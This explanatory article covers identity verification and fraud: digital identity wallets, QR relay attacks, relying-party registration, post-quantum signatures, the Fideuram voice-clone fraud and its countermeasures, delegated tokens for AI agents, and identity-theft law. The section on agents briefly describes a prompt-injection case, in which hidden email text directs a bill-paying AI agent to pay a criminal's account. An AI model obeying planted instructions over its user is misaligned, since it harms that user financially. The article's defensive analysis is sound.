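A deepfake does not help a criminal present Ana's credential, because the bank does not check what she looks like. Ana may unlock the wallet with her face, but her own phone checks it, and a criminal in another country cannot submit a video to that check.

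This table compares the wallet with the earlier example, in which the bank's software performed exactly at NIST's limits and each criminal had one attempt:

| What the criminal has | Document photo or chip, plus selfie | Wallet credential |
|---|---|---|
| **A forged licence with their own face** | about 10 in 100 get through | fails, because there is no agency signature |
| **Ana's real passport and a good deepfake of her** | about 7 in 100 get through | fails, because the key is on Ana's phone |
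| **Ana's phone and PIN** | still needs a document and a face | gets through |
| **Ana's cooperation, through deception or threats** | gets through | gets through |

**Stolen phones.** A wallet is weaker than a selfie check against someone who has Ana's phone and PIN. An unlocked phone alone should not be enough, since the wallet asks her to unlock it again, but a thief may have watched her type the PIN. The bank could close much of this gap by also asking for a selfie and comparing it with the portrait in the agency-signed credential. The thief would then need the phone, the PIN and a deepfake that passes the liveness check. But the selfie would bring back some of the false rejections that a wallet avoids.

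Signed credentials don't prevent someone from coercing or tricking Ana into approving a request. An abusive partner can stand over her while she approves it, or a caller posing as the bank's fraud department can tell her to approve it in order to "cancel a payment". The name on the wallet's screen may make her suspicious, but the cryptographic checks succeed in both cases.

**Wrongful issuance.** A criminal can also trick the agency into issuing a genuine credential in Ana's name to the criminal's own phone. Every later check will then succeed. The agency can prevent this more easily than a bank, because it has Ana's photograph on file and can compare it with the applicant's face. A criminal who put their own face on a forged licence would fail that comparison, but a good deepfake of Ana could still pass if the agency enrols people remotely.

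Suppose 100 criminals each have a good deepfake of a different person, and each wants to open accounts at 20 banks. All the liveness checks let 7% of the deepfakes through. If every bank runs its own selfie check and the errors are independent, the criminals open

100 × 20 × 0.07 = 140 accounts

on average, and about 77 of the 100 victims have at least one account opened in their name. If the banks rely on wallets and the agency uses the same liveness check for enrolment, seven criminals get a credential and use it at all 20 banks. That also makes 140 accounts, but there are only seven victims, each with 20 fraudulent accounts.

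Correlated errors would bring the number of victims in the first case below 77. Still, wallets concentrate the risk in one check, so it is worth spending much more on that check. If the agency required a visit to an office, all 140 accounts would become much harder to open. Few online banks could require a visit from every new customer. The agency could also revoke a wrongly issued credential to stop further use, although each bank would still have to find and close the accounts it had already opened.

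### Requests relayed from a fake site

A fake website can misuse a wallet without forging anything. Germany's interior ministry (BMI), which is developing the country's wallet, explains the attack in BMI's *Sitzungsübergreifende Sicherheitslücken erkennen und beheben*, a 2025 post on vulnerabilities that span two sessions. With Ana's bank, it would go like this:

1. Ana opens `anabank-help.example` on her laptop and chooses to sign in with her wallet.
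2. The criminal's server opens the real site, `anabank.example`, makes the same choice and receives a QR code.
3. The fake page displays that code, and Ana scans it with her phone.
4. The wallet confirms that the request really comes from the bank and shows the bank's name. Ana expected this, so she approves.
5. The wallet sends its response directly to the bank over an encrypted connection.
6. The bank sees that the challenge belongs to the session the criminal started, and signs the criminal in as Ana.

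In this attack, called session fixation, both signatures are valid and the response contains the right challenge and identifier. The wallet correctly showed Ana who was asking, but it could not show her whose session she was approving.

If Ana opens the fake page on the phone that holds her wallet, the bank can stop the attack. After she approves, the wallet sends her back to a browser on the phone with a fresh secret from the bank. The bank releases the result only to a browser that has both the secret and the original session. Ana's browser has the secret and the criminal's has the session, so neither gets the result. BMI warns that developers can easily get this check wrong. The check also blocks honest users if the wallet opens a different browser from the one they started in.

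The defence does not work when Ana scans a code on her laptop, because the wallet on her phone cannot return her to the laptop's browser. This makes a scanned code weaker than a link on the same phone. BMI goes through several fixes that people often propose and explains why each fails:

- **Codes that work only once.** The criminal needs to use the code only once.
- **Codes that expire quickly.** Software can copy a code to the fake page in about a second.
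- **Signed codes.** The bank's signature remains valid when the code appears on another site.
- **An extra number to type in.** The fake page can relay the number too.
- **Asking users to compare web addresses.** People do not do this reliably, and the wallet has just told them that their data is going to the right bank.

These fixes fail for much the same reason that six-digit codes do.

### Tying a request to a web address

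Passkeys solve the relay problem by having the browser check the page's address. The Digital Credentials API, which lets websites request credentials through the browser, makes a similar check possible for wallets. In W3C's draft *Digital Credentials* (2025), the user sees a list of credentials that match the website's request.

According to BMI, this defeats the relay because the browser gives the wallet both the request and the address of the page that made it. If the fake page relays the bank's request, the wallet detects that `anabank.example` signed it but `anabank-help.example` sent it, and can refuse. The wallet can also put the page's address in its signed response so that the bank can check it. The fake page cannot change the address, because the browser supplies it.

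If the wallet is on a phone and the browser is on another device, the two devices can use Bluetooth to confirm that they are close together. A criminal who started the session in another country would fail this check.

| How the request reaches the wallet | What ties it to the page Ana is looking at | What happens to a relayed request |
|---|---|---|
| **A link on the same phone** | a secret returned to the original browser | fails, if the bank does this correctly |
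| **A QR code on another device** | nothing | succeeds |
| **The browser API** | the page's address, plus Bluetooth between devices | fails, unless the criminal is nearby or controls the browser |

BMI calls the API the only practical solution for requests between devices, though it acknowledges drawbacks in other areas. It is arguing for adoption in a European debate over whether to use the API. One likely concern is that wallets would depend more on the few companies that make browsers and phone operating systems. BMI responds that everyone who uses the web already has to trust their browser.

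The API protects Ana only if her bank stops accepting the weaker plain QR code. If the bank keeps it for customers with old browsers, the criminal can choose that option on the real site and show Ana the resulting code.

### Registering the organisations that ask

A criminal may want Ana's identity data itself, for use elsewhere. The fake site could then send her wallet a request of its own instead of relaying the bank's. The EU tries to prevent this by requiring relying parties to register before they can ask. BMI's *Wallet Relying Party Authentication* lists four steps:

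1. The organisation registers with a national registrar, which checks its identity.
2. It obtains an access certificate, a signed file that it uses to prove its identity to wallets.
3. It registers which facts it will request and why.
4. It obtains a registration certificate, which lists those facts and purposes.

A wallet checks the access certificate when it receives a request. A 2024 version of the European Commission's *Annex 2 High-Level Requirements* made this check mandatory and barred wallets from sending anything before the user agrees. The wallet can also compare the request with the organisation's registered purposes. If a shop that registered to check ages asked for Ana's home address, the wallet would warn her. Under the Commission's rules, member states should publish their registers in a form that people and software can read, so journalists and researchers could look for organisations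 that ask for too much.

This should make wallet data much harder to phish. A fake site with no certificate cannot prove that it is a registered organisation, however closely it resembles the bank. The wallet checks this for Ana, whereas on an ordinary website she has to notice a small difference in the address herself.

Certificates do not stop relayed requests, because those carry the real bank's certificate. Criminals also have other options:

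- They can ask for a photograph of Ana's licence instead and claim that the wallet service is down. The photograph would still be useful at any bank that accepts pictures.
- They can register a company that looks legitimate and ask for data under its name. The registrar's checks would at least leave a record of who registered it.
- They can break into a registered organisation and use its certificate, or steal the data it has already collected.
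- They can persuade Ana to ignore a warning that a request asks for too much.

Stolen wallet data has an extra drawback for victims because a buyer can use the issuer's signature to confirm that the data is genuine. This is not usually possible with a list of stolen names and addresses. But if relying parties require key binding, the buyer cannot use the data to pose as Ana through a wallet.

Registrars also have to remove dishonest organisations quickly. The Italian wallet documentation, Italia's *Relying Party Instance*, allows an access certificate to be revoked if a court or supervisor reports illegal activity. It also recommends a grace period during which a relying party can keep using an expired certificate. This helps an honest shop that forgot to renew, but it also gives a criminal who has stolen the certificate's key more time to use it if nobody has noticed the theft.

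### How far the rollout has got

EU member states must offer their residents a wallet by 24 December 2026. In September, Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported that only three of the 27 countries had delivered one and that the other 24 would miss the deadline. Euronews' *EU digital identity wallet* (2026) named Italy, France and Finland as the countries furthest ahead, but did not say whether they were the three that had delivered.

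In early December, Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) quoted Gatis Ozols, a senior Latvian official for digital policy, as saying that practically no country would meet the deadline. Latvia is still working on its regulations and procurement, and expects to launch in the first half of 2027.

"Three" and "practically no country" may both be right, because a country can have a working app that does not yet meet every EU requirement. According to Ozols, the European Commission is still developing the certification requirements. Biometric Update's *Conformance framework for EU Digital Identity Wallets arrives with ARF v3.0* reports that version 3 of the EU's technical blueprint introduced shared tests for wallets, but the tests are still in development. The Commission published amendments to several of the underlying regulations in July 2026,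 five months before the deadline.

The regulation on registering relying parties also applies from 24 December 2026, but two related European standards were unfinished in June, according to slides by Boldrin. One covers the data in the registers and the other covers how software reads them. Until they are ready, countries risk building registers that other countries' wallets cannot use.

Ana will not be able to open a bank account with her wallet right away, because the EU's 2024 identity regulation gives banks about another year, until late 2027, to start accepting wallets. Customers do not have to use one.

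The United States has no national deadline for issuing digital credentials, because the states issue driving licences. By the end of 2025, about 20 states and territories offered mobile licences, and security checkpoints at more than 250 airports accepted them. Identity is easier to verify at an airport than in online banking, because an officer can compare the traveller with the signed portrait.

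Banks have been slower to accept mobile licences. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence has been working with banks, state agencies and technology companies on a demonstration in which customers use a mobile licence to open an account online. US banks must also obtain a taxpayer identification number, usually a Social Security number, which a driving licence does not contain. The mobile licence would still add protection, because a criminal who had stolen Ana's number would not have the key on her phone.

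Federal support has been inconsistent. In January 2025, President Biden signed an executive order that encouraged agencies to accept digital identity documents for public benefits and to help states develop mobile licences. President Trump removed those provisions in June 2025. States can still develop the licences, but a bank that operates nationally has less reason to build a system that many of its customers cannot use.

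### Preparing for quantum computers

Most of these systems use elliptic-curve signatures. The examples in the SD-JWT standard use ES256, which is also common for passkeys, and mobile licences use signatures from the same family. A large enough quantum computer could calculate a private key from the matching public key. Anyone with such a computer could then sign a licence for any person, in the name of any agency whose public key was known.

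The hashes that hide Erika's address would hold up much better. The best known quantum method for guessing a 128-bit salt would still take about 2⁶⁴ steps for each possible value, one after another, and issuers can use longer salts. The main task is therefore to replace the signatures, which means changing several things:

- Agencies need new signing keys and have to reissue every credential.
- Phones need to create and protect the new kind of key.
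- Banks need software that checks the new signatures, and updated lists of agencies' public keys.
- Registrars need to replace relying parties' certificates.

The format itself can stay, because Fett and colleagues leave the choice of signature method to each application. One option is ML-DSA, a signature method that NIST standardised in 2024 to resist quantum computers. It needs more space:

| | ES256 | ML-DSA-44, the smallest version |
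|---|---|---|
| **Agency's signature** | 64 bytes | 2,420 bytes |
| **Phone's public key** | 64 bytes | 1,312 bytes |
| **Phone's signature** | 64 bytes | 2,420 bytes |
| **Total** | 192 bytes | 6,152 bytes |

The total is 32 times larger but still much smaller than a typical photograph, so it should cause little trouble online. Phones are likely to be the bigger problem, because many keep private keys in a protected chip that may not support ML-DSA, and a software update may not be able to add support. Governments would then have to wait for people to replace their phones or accept keys with weaker protection.

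ML-DSA relies on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In late November 2026, Anthropic published a new quantum attack on some related lattice problems. NIST assessed the findings and said in its *NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* (December 2026) that it remained confident in its standards. Agencies therefore have no reason to postpone the move, but they should make sure they can change signature methods again. They could also sign credentials with SLH-DSA, another NIST standard, which relies only on hash functions. Its signatures are at least 7,856 bytes long.

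In a 2024 draft plan, NIST proposed ending the use of elliptic-curve signatures by 2035. The agencies' keys are the most urgent to replace, because a criminal who worked out one of them could forge credentials for everyone in the state, while working out the key on Ana's phone would expose only Ana. Banks would also have to stop accepting the old signatures once the new ones were in place, or criminals could keep forging them.

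## Verifying who is calling, writing or giving an order

In February 2026, the chairman of Fideuram, the private banking arm of Italy's largest lender, Intesa Sanpaolo, received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from Intesa's chief executive and asked for urgent help with an overseas transaction. Someone who sounded like a senior partner at a prominent law firm then phoned to confirm the request. The chairman told his finance department to make a series of transfers, which sent €95 million abroad, according to Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026). Two people familiar with the case told Reuters that the fraudsters had copied the lawyer's voice with AI.

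Reuters' sources said that the authorities had recovered roughly €53 million and that some €36 million was still missing, which leaves about €6 million unexplained. Williams (2026), in *Stealing 100 million with a Whatsapp*, gives figures from a Milan court's seizure decree that add up: €95.18 million sent, €42.565 million returned, €13.1 million blocked at a Portuguese bank and about €39.5 million missing. La Stampa's *Banche, truffa con l'Ai* also puts the loss at €39.5 million.

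This was authorised fraud, so a stronger sign-in for the chairman would not have stopped it. Nobody had authenticated the "chief executive" who asked him to give the order.

The best-known earlier case is from 2024, when an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, sent fraudsters about $25 million. Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026) recounts that the employee was suspicious of the first message but then joined a video meeting in which a deepfake of the finance chief confirmed the request.

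### How the fraudsters built their story

Williams and Il Post describe the Fideuram fraud in more detail than Reuters. Together, their accounts give this sequence:

1. **The message to the chairman.** It came from a number he did not recognise as the chief executive's, but the tone was familiar. The sender described the secret purchase of a foreign bank, which had to go through Fideuram to prevent a leak.
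2. **The lawyer's call.** The chairman knew the real lawyer personally, and the voice sounded right to him.
3. **The paperwork.** The "lawyer" sent a confidentiality agreement, a power of attorney apparently signed by Intesa's top management, and eleven payment instructions on the firm's letterhead. Emails that seemed to come from the firm gave the account details.
4. **The message to the head of finance.** Someone posing as a chief executive told him on WhatsApp to expect a request from the chairman for urgent, confidential transfers.
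5. **The transfers.** The chairman made that request, which seemed to confirm the message, and eleven payments left between 23 and 25 February.

AI supplied only the voice in this fraud. The voice may have mattered a great deal, since people often mistake a cloned voice for the real speaker, but fraudsters can manage without one. Milan prosecutors are also investigating a case from May in which a manager at another bank approved more than €23.8 million in payments after receiving emails from what seemed to be a colleague's mailbox. According to BusinessOnline's *Dopo i presidenti di Banca Intesa e Fideuram, altra 2 banche truffate* (2026), not all reports say a cloned voice was used in every Milan case.

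### Which domain sent an email

Anyone can write any address in the "From" line of an email. Three linked standards let the receiving mail server check the domain, the part after the @ sign. Suppose Ana's bank sends its email from `anabank.example`:

- **SPF** (Sender Policy Framework): the bank publishes a list of the servers that may send its email, and the receiving server checks whether the message came from one of them.
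- **DKIM** (DomainKeys Identified Mail): the bank's server signs each message, and the receiving server checks the signature with a public key that the bank publishes.
- **DMARC** (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance): the receiving server checks that the domain in the "From" line matches one that passed SPF or DKIM. The bank also publishes what it would like to happen to messages that fail.

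SPF and DKIM need DMARC alongside them because neither has to cover the address Ana sees. SPF checks a separate return address, which mail programs usually hide, so a criminal could pass SPF with their own domain and still write `anabank.example` in the "From" line.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published the current version of DMARC in May 2026 as *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026). Organisations had widely used the 2015 version, but it was only an informational document and never went through the IETF's formal standards process, as the email blog EmailKarma points out. Under both versions, the bank can ask other mail servers to reject messages that fail its checks but cannot force them to.

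DMARC proves that a message came from a domain, and a criminal has several ways to work with that:

| What the criminal does | DMARC result |
|---|---|
| Writes `anabank.example` in the "From" line of an email from another server | fails |
| Registers `anabank-help.example` and sends email from it | passes |
| Opens a free email account under the name "Ana's Bank" | passes |
| Breaks into a real mailbox at the bank | passes |

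The second and third methods work because people read names more carefully than domains, and many phones show only the name. The last method is the hardest to notice. Italy's state police, the Polizia di Stato, describe an older case in which criminals intercepted a Bosnian customer's emails to an Italian machinery supplier. They replied from the supplier's own address with new bank details, and the customer paid €600,000 into the wrong account. If a criminal sends a message through the supplier's real mail server, it should pass all three checks.

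### Which number a call came from

Callers can also fake the number that appears on a phone's screen. STIR/SHAKEN, a pair of standards used mainly in North America, has the caller's phone company sign a short statement containing the calling number, the number called and the time. The recipient's phone company checks the signature. The statement also contains one of three grades:

- **A:** the phone company knows the customer and knows that the customer may use this number.
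- **B:** it knows the customer but not whether the customer may use the number.
- **C:** it only passed the call on, for example from a foreign network.

Even an A attestation covers only the caller's right to use the number, not the speaker's identity. A criminal who rents a number under a front company's name can get an A for every call. The signature is also lost if the call passes through older equipment that cannot carry it.

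Still, the system makes it harder to call Ana from what looks like her bank's number. Italy took a simpler approach in 2025 and told phone companies to block calls that arrive from abroad with an Italian number, with exceptions for travellers. Neither measure covers WhatsApp messages and calls, which do not use the phone network.

### Whether the bank is really on the line

A bank can confirm its own calls through its app. Monzo, a British online bank, introduced this in 2023. A customer who gets a call from someone claiming to be from the bank can open the app to see whether an employee is on the phone with them. The app receives this information over an encrypted connection to an account the customer has already signed in to, so the check does not depend on the caller's voice or number.

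A criminal could phone the bank pretending to be Ana and call the real Ana at the same time. If the app showed every call linked to her account, it would show that the bank was on the line. The bank can prevent this by showing only calls its own staff have made. The criminal can still claim to be from the police, a phone company or another bank, none of which appear in the app.

The same idea could work inside a company. If executives gave instructions only through a work chat system that required a passkey, a stranger with a new WhatsApp account could not pose as the chief executive there. The fraudster would have to take over the executive's account or talk the chairman into using WhatsApp. At Fideuram, the demand for secrecy gave the chairman a reason to avoid the usual channels.

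### Whose account the money is going to

Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to compare the payee's name with the account number before a customer approves a transfer in euros. The payer's bank sends both to the payee's bank, which returns one of four answers: the name matches, it nearly matches, it does not match, or the check is not possible. For a near match, the payer also sees the correct name. Customers can still pay after a warning.

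The check works well when a criminal has to lie about who owns the account. Intesa Sanpaolo's *truffa fondi da salvare*, a warning to customers, describes callers who pose as the bank's fraud department or the police and persuade people to move their savings to a "safe" account, supposedly just opened in their own name, that really belongs to the criminal. If Ana entered her own name as the payee, the check would report a mismatch. It would also report one if a customer entered the machinery supplier's name with a criminal's account number.

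Checking the payee's name is much less useful when the criminal can choose the name. Fideuram's first transfer went to a Portuguese company called Vertentarticulada. The chairman had no earlier relationship with this company, and so no known name to compare with the one in the instructions. If the instructions gave the account holder's real name, the check would have reported a match. The rules protect banks' customers, so they may not have covered a bank paying from its own account, and they do not extend to accounts in Hong Kong.

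### Orders that carry a company's signature

The forged power of attorney worked because the chairman judged it by its appearance. A digital signature would have given him something to check. Suppose Intesa's chief executive had a credential stating his role and how much he may order the group's companies to pay. For each order, his phone would compute

*s* = Sign(private key, H(order number ‖ payer ‖ payee ‖ account ‖ amount ‖ date))

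Fideuram's payment software would then check four things:

1. The credential comes from an issuer that Fideuram trusts and is still valid.
2. It gives the holder authority to order this kind of payment.
3. The amount is within the holder's limit.
4. The signature matches the order and the key in the credential.

The order number prevents a criminal from submitting the same order twice.

Parts of this already exist. EU law gives a "qualified" electronic signature, the strictest kind, the same legal effect as a handwritten one. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation, which oversees a worldwide system of company identification numbers, has developed credentials for companies and the people who act for them. The foundation authorises issuers to give companies their credentials, and a company can then have credentials issued to its officers. A bank can trace the signatures on an officer's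 credential back to the foundation. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a wallet for businesses that would store and exchange such credentials.

The arrangement helps only if the bank refuses unsigned orders. According to Il Post, the false chief executive told the chairman that technical problems prevented Intesa from acting directly. A fraudster could use the same excuse to explain a missing signature. It is therefore safer for the payment software to enforce the rule, so that a chairman in a hurry cannot waive it.

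The software also has to require a signature from the person who supposedly made the decision. If it had required only the chairman's signature, he would have given it. This check still fails if fraudsters deceive the real chief executive, and it depends on the company promptly cancelling the credentials of officers who leave.

### Calling back

The cheapest defence against an unusual request needs no new technology. The recipient ends the conversation and calls the supposed sender on a number they already had. In its warning about "safe" accounts, Intesa similarly advises customers to hang up and contact the bank directly.

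Williams reports that the chairman knew the chief executive's real number and that the message came from a different one. Calling the real number would very probably have ended the fraud on the first day. To deceive the chairman on that call, the fraudsters would have needed a clone of the chief executive's voice and control of his phone line, which they might have gained by persuading his mobile operator to move his number to their SIM card.

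The phone number used to check a request must come from a source outside the message, such as the company directory. A call to the number on the lawyer's letterhead might only have reached the fraudsters. To confirm a changed account number, the payer should call the supplier rather than reply by email, because the reply could go to a criminal reading the supplier's mailbox.

People understandably skip the verification call because it can feel insulting to ask a chief executive to prove who he is. The impostor had also said that the deal was urgent and secret. A company can make the call less awkward by requiring it for every payment above a certain amount, whoever asks, so that the employee does not have to decide whether the boss seems suspicious.

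### A second approval

Many companies require two people to release a large payment. How much this helps depends on whether the second person makes an independent check:

P(both deceived) = P(first deceived) × P(second deceived, given that the first was)

Suppose a request needs approval from two employees, and a fraudster has a 20% chance of deceiving any one employee. If the two decide independently, the chance of deceiving both is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. But if the second approves 80% of the requests that a deceived senior colleague passes on, the fraud has a 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% chance of success, and the second approval prevents only a fifth of the frauds that would have succeeded with one approver.

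At Fideuram, the fraudsters prepared the head of finance separately. The request he then received did come from the chairman, so checking the chairman's identity would not have exposed the fraud. The head of finance needed to check where the order had started. Each man had received a message from a stranger, and because the two messages appeared to confirm each other, both men were more confident than either would probably have been alone.

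A better rule would have the second person contact whoever gave the order without going through the first. It also helps if outsiders cannot easily find out who that second person is.

### Holding a payment

The court's figures, as Williams reports them, show how quickly the money left:

| Date | Transfers | Destination | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 February | 1 | Portugal | €4.98 million |
| 24 February | 6 | Portugal | about €47.6 million |
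| 25 February | 4 | Hong Kong | €42.565 million |

On 25 February, Banco BPI, a Portuguese bank that had received some of the money, told Fideuram that the transactions looked suspicious. Reuters' sources, however, credit Fideuram with noticing the irregularities and warning other banks. They also say the money went mainly to China and Hong Kong, but according to the court's figures more than half went to Portugal. Fideuram got back everything it had sent to Hong Kong on 25 February. All the missing money had gone to Portugal on the previous two days, so acting quickly probably mattered more to recovering the money than how far it had been sent.

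If Fideuram had let the first transfer go but held all later payments to new payees for 48 hours, the six transfers of 24 February would have been due to leave on 26 February, a day after the warning. If the first transfer alone had been enough to make Banco BPI suspicious, Fideuram would have lost at most €4.98 million. But the Portuguese bank may have reacted to the larger payments that followed, in which case holding them would have delayed the warning too.

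A delay is therefore much more useful if somebody has to do something during it, such as calling the chief executive. A company normally plans a €95 million purchase weeks ahead and can wait two days, but someone paying a plumber cannot. It makes more sense to hold only large payments to new payees. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to delay a payment by up to four business days, but only if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud.

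### The Fideuram fraud, measure by measure

The table depends on the reported sequence being correct. The reports do not give the exact address used to send the law firm's emails or the number used for the lawyer's call.

| Measure | Where it applies in the sequence | Would it have stopped the fraud? | What the fraudsters would have needed instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SPF, DKIM and DMARC** | the "law firm's" emails | only those that used the firm's exact domain, if the firm had asked for rejection | a similar domain or a hacked mailbox |
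| **STIR/SHAKEN** | the lawyer's call | no; Italy does not use it, and it could at most have exposed a faked number | a number of their own |
| **Call confirmation in a bank's app** | nowhere | no; it covers a bank's calls to its customers | nothing more |
| **Payee-name check** | the transfers to Portugal | probably not | accounts in the names they gave, which they may well have had |
| **Signed order** | the first message and the power of attorney | yes, if the software refused unsigned orders | the chief executive's key, or his approval through deception |
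| **Call-back on a known number** | the first message, and again at the head of finance | very probably | control of the chief executive's phone line and a clone of his voice |
| **Two-person release** | the chairman's request to the head of finance | no; they deceived both | a second false message, which they sent |
| **Payment delay** | the transfers from 24 February | perhaps most of the loss | a story that would survive two more days |

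The two measures most likely to have worked both require confirmation from the person who supposedly gave the order. The email, phone and account checks confirm less, and the fraudsters could pass most of them with their own domain, phone number and company bank account. Of the two measures, only calling back could have been introduced by Fideuram in an afternoon.

### Software that acts for someone

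An order may also come from an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own. Suppose Ana wants an agent to pay her electricity bill each month. She could give it her password, but then the bank could not tell the agent from Ana, and the agent could do everything she can. The OpenID Foundation, the standards body behind OpenID4VP, argued in an October 2025 paper on identity for AI agents that agents should instead use delegated authority that identifies both the user and the agent.

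The IETF already has standards for most of the steps, as extensions of OAuth, the system that lets people give one app limited access to their account at another company. With Ana's bank, they could fit together like this:

1. The agent asks the bank for permission to make a specific kind of payment. A 2023 standard, Rich Authorization Requests, lets it state details such as the payee, account and amount.
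2. The bank shows Ana the request. She signs in with her passkey and approves it.
3. The bank issues a token, a signed statement of what the agent may do.
4. The agent sends the token with each payment order and signs the request with its own private key.
5. The bank checks the token, the agent's signature and the limits before it pays.

The token would contain roughly this:

| Part of the token | Example | What it is for |
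|---|---|---|
| **Subject** | Ana | identifies the person whose authority the agent uses |
| **Actor** | Ana's bill-paying agent | identifies the program that is acting |
| **Limits** | one payment a month to the electricity company, up to €150 | restricts what the bank will accept |
| **Expiry** | 31 December | ends the permission if Ana forgets about it |
| **Key** | a digest of the agent's public key | makes a copied token useless without the private key |

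The separate entries for subject and actor come from OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, a 2020 standard. They let the bank record that the agent made a payment for Ana, and let Ana cancel the agent's access without changing her own sign-in. A draft submitted to the IETF in 2025 would add the agent's identity to the request in step 1, so Ana could see which agent she was approving. In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence proposed a project to work out how organisations can apply existing identity standards to agents.

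Delegation gets harder when one agent hands work to another. Ana's assistant might ask a travel agent's software to book a hotel, and that software might ask a payment agent to pay. Token Exchange can list the whole chain, but under the standard a server should base access only on the current actor and treat the earlier ones as information. The standard does not itself guarantee that each agent gets narrower powers than the one before, so the server that issues each new token has to enforce that.

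The token also works only where a company's software can read it. If Ana's agent phones the bank and speaks in a natural voice, the employee has no token to check. The bank could send a request to Ana's app and wait for her to approve it, which would work equally well if a human assistant called for her.

None of this shows that the agent is doing what Ana wants. A criminal could send her an email with hidden text telling the agent to pay a new account. If the agent obeyed, its order would have a valid token and signature, much as Fideuram's chairman gave a genuine order after fraudsters had deceived him. The limits then determine how much Ana can lose. If the token names the electricity company's account, the bank refuses to pay any other. If it lets the agent choose the payee, the criminal can take up to €150 a month until Ana notices. With no limits, the criminal can take whatever is in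 the account.

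## What the rules require against identity theft

If a criminal gets past these checks and opens an account in Ana's name, or talks her into sending her savings away, how well she recovers depends largely on how far the law requires others to look for the fraud, tell her about it, correct the records, cancel a stolen credential and refund the money. US standards are most detailed about the early steps, and European law about the later ones.

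### Looking for the fraud

NIST requires any identity proofing service that follows its guidelines to run a fraud management programme, with documented procedures for detecting, investigating, reporting and resolving fraud. Some checks are compulsory and others are not:

| Required | Only recommended |
|---|---|
| Check death records | Check whether the applicant's phone number has recently moved to a new user or device |
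| Look for warning signs in the connection, such as a blocklisted proxy server | Check how long the phone or email account has existed |
| Guard against employees who collude with criminals | Have independent testers try to defeat the fraud checks |
| Have a way to warn relying parties about suspected and confirmed fraud | Send those warnings in real time |

The death-record check stops criminals who use a dead person's details, but it does nothing for Ana. At IAL1 and IAL2, a service may link an applicant to an identity by sending a code to a phone number. A criminal who has taken over Ana's number would receive that code and might not need a deepfake of her face. The phone number check would expose the takeover, but it is optional, perhaps because honest people change phones too.

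The guidelines bind only US federal agencies and the identity-proofing companies that work for them. Separate federal "red flags" rules require banks to have a written programme for spotting identity theft, but each bank decides which warning signs suit its business.

A new EU payment services regulation would require banks to have technical safeguards against criminals who imitate their calls, texts and emails, according to the agreed text published by the Council of the EU. Member countries would have to set the maximum fine for neglecting fraud prevention at 10% or more of a bank's annual turnover. If a customer raised their spending limit by app or phone, the change would by default take effect only after four hours, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026). The delay would prevent a caller who had talked the customer into raising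 the limit from emptying the account at once.

This regulation is not yet law. The member states approved it by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October, according to *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026). A committee of the European Parliament approved it on 1 December, and the full Parliament is due to vote on 14 December. Most of the rules would apply 21 months after the regulation enters into force, so autumn 2028 is the earliest likely date.

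### Telling the victim

When someone passes identity proofing, NIST requires the service to send a notice to a postal address or phone number it has validated for the claimed identity. Email is enough only at Identity Assurance Level 1 (IAL1). The notice must name the service, give the date of the check and explain how the recipient can dispute the check.

If the criminal has taken over Ana's phone number, a notice sent by text goes to the criminal. A letter would still reach her, but the service may choose either. The service also has to send a notice only when identity proofing succeeds. A criminal could fail at 20 services in Ana's name without any of them having to notify her, although those attempts would be a good reason for her to watch her accounts.

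### Correcting the records

Once Ana disputes the account, the service must respond under its own fraud and complaints policies. NIST requires the service to make its complaints procedure easy to find and use, and to assess whether the procedure resolves problems, but sets no deadline. For complaints about payments, the new EU regulation would give banks 15 business days to reply, or 35 in exceptional cases.

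The same procedure has to help honest people whom a fraud check has wrongly rejected, such as someone mistakenly recorded as dead. NIST recommends that a trained person review these cases too. These people may find it harder to clear their names elsewhere, because a proofing service must be able to warn relying parties about mere suspicions, but NIST only encourages relying parties to report back what their investigations found.

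US law is stricter about debts in Ana's name. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, unlike the NIST guidelines, binds private companies. A credit bureau must block information resulting from identity theft within four business days of receiving her identity theft report and supporting documents. A business that dealt with the thief generally has 30 days to give her copies of the application and transaction records. Ana has to prove her identity to use these rights, which is a problem when a criminal has copies of the same documents.

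### Bills in Congress

The main pending US bill on identity theft is the Stop Identity Fraud and Identity Theft Act (*H.R. 7270*). Republican Pete Sessions and Democrat Bill Foster introduced it in the House of Representatives on 27 January 2026, and the House referred it to three committees.

The *Stop Identity Fraud and Identity Theft Act of 2026* would give the Treasury a year to set up grants for states that develop secure digital credentials, such as mobile driving licences (Congress.wiki). The systems would have to follow NIST guidance and guard against deepfakes. States would have to reserve at least 10% of the money to help people obtain the physical documents or checks they need. States could not make digital credentials compulsory or use the grants to stop issuing physical ones.

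The bill would therefore bring NIST's guidance to some agencies that issue licences, but only in states that chose to take the money. It deals mainly with preventing identity theft rather than compensating victims. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027. Foster has introduced versions of an earlier bill, the Improving Digital Identity Act, in every Congress since 2020, according to Route Fifty's *US needs an agency to call ‘balls and strikes’ on digital IDs* (2025), and none has become law.

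A House committee advanced a package of bills on 30 June that would give banks more flexibility to fight payment fraud, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Gain New Fraud Tools as House Panel Advances Payments Bills* (2026). Members disagreed about whether federal standards should replace state ones. In August 2025, the Treasury asked for public comments on using digital identity checks, among other tools, to detect crime involving digital assets, but this request does not create any duties.

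### Cancelling a wallet

The EU's wallet rules come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1183* (2024), which amended an older regulation on electronic identification, known as eIDAS. Four of its articles matter most to a victim:

| Article | Subject | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| **5a** | Ana's control of her wallet | She can see which relying parties received her data, report a suspicious request to the data protection authority, and have the wallet revoked free of charge |
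| **5c** | Certification | A certificate lasts up to five years, with a vulnerability assessment every two years |
| **5e** | Security breaches | The country must suspend an affected wallet without undue delay, and withdraw it if nobody has fixed the problem within three months |
| **11** | Liability | Countries, issuers and operators are liable for certain failures, if they acted intentionally or negligently |

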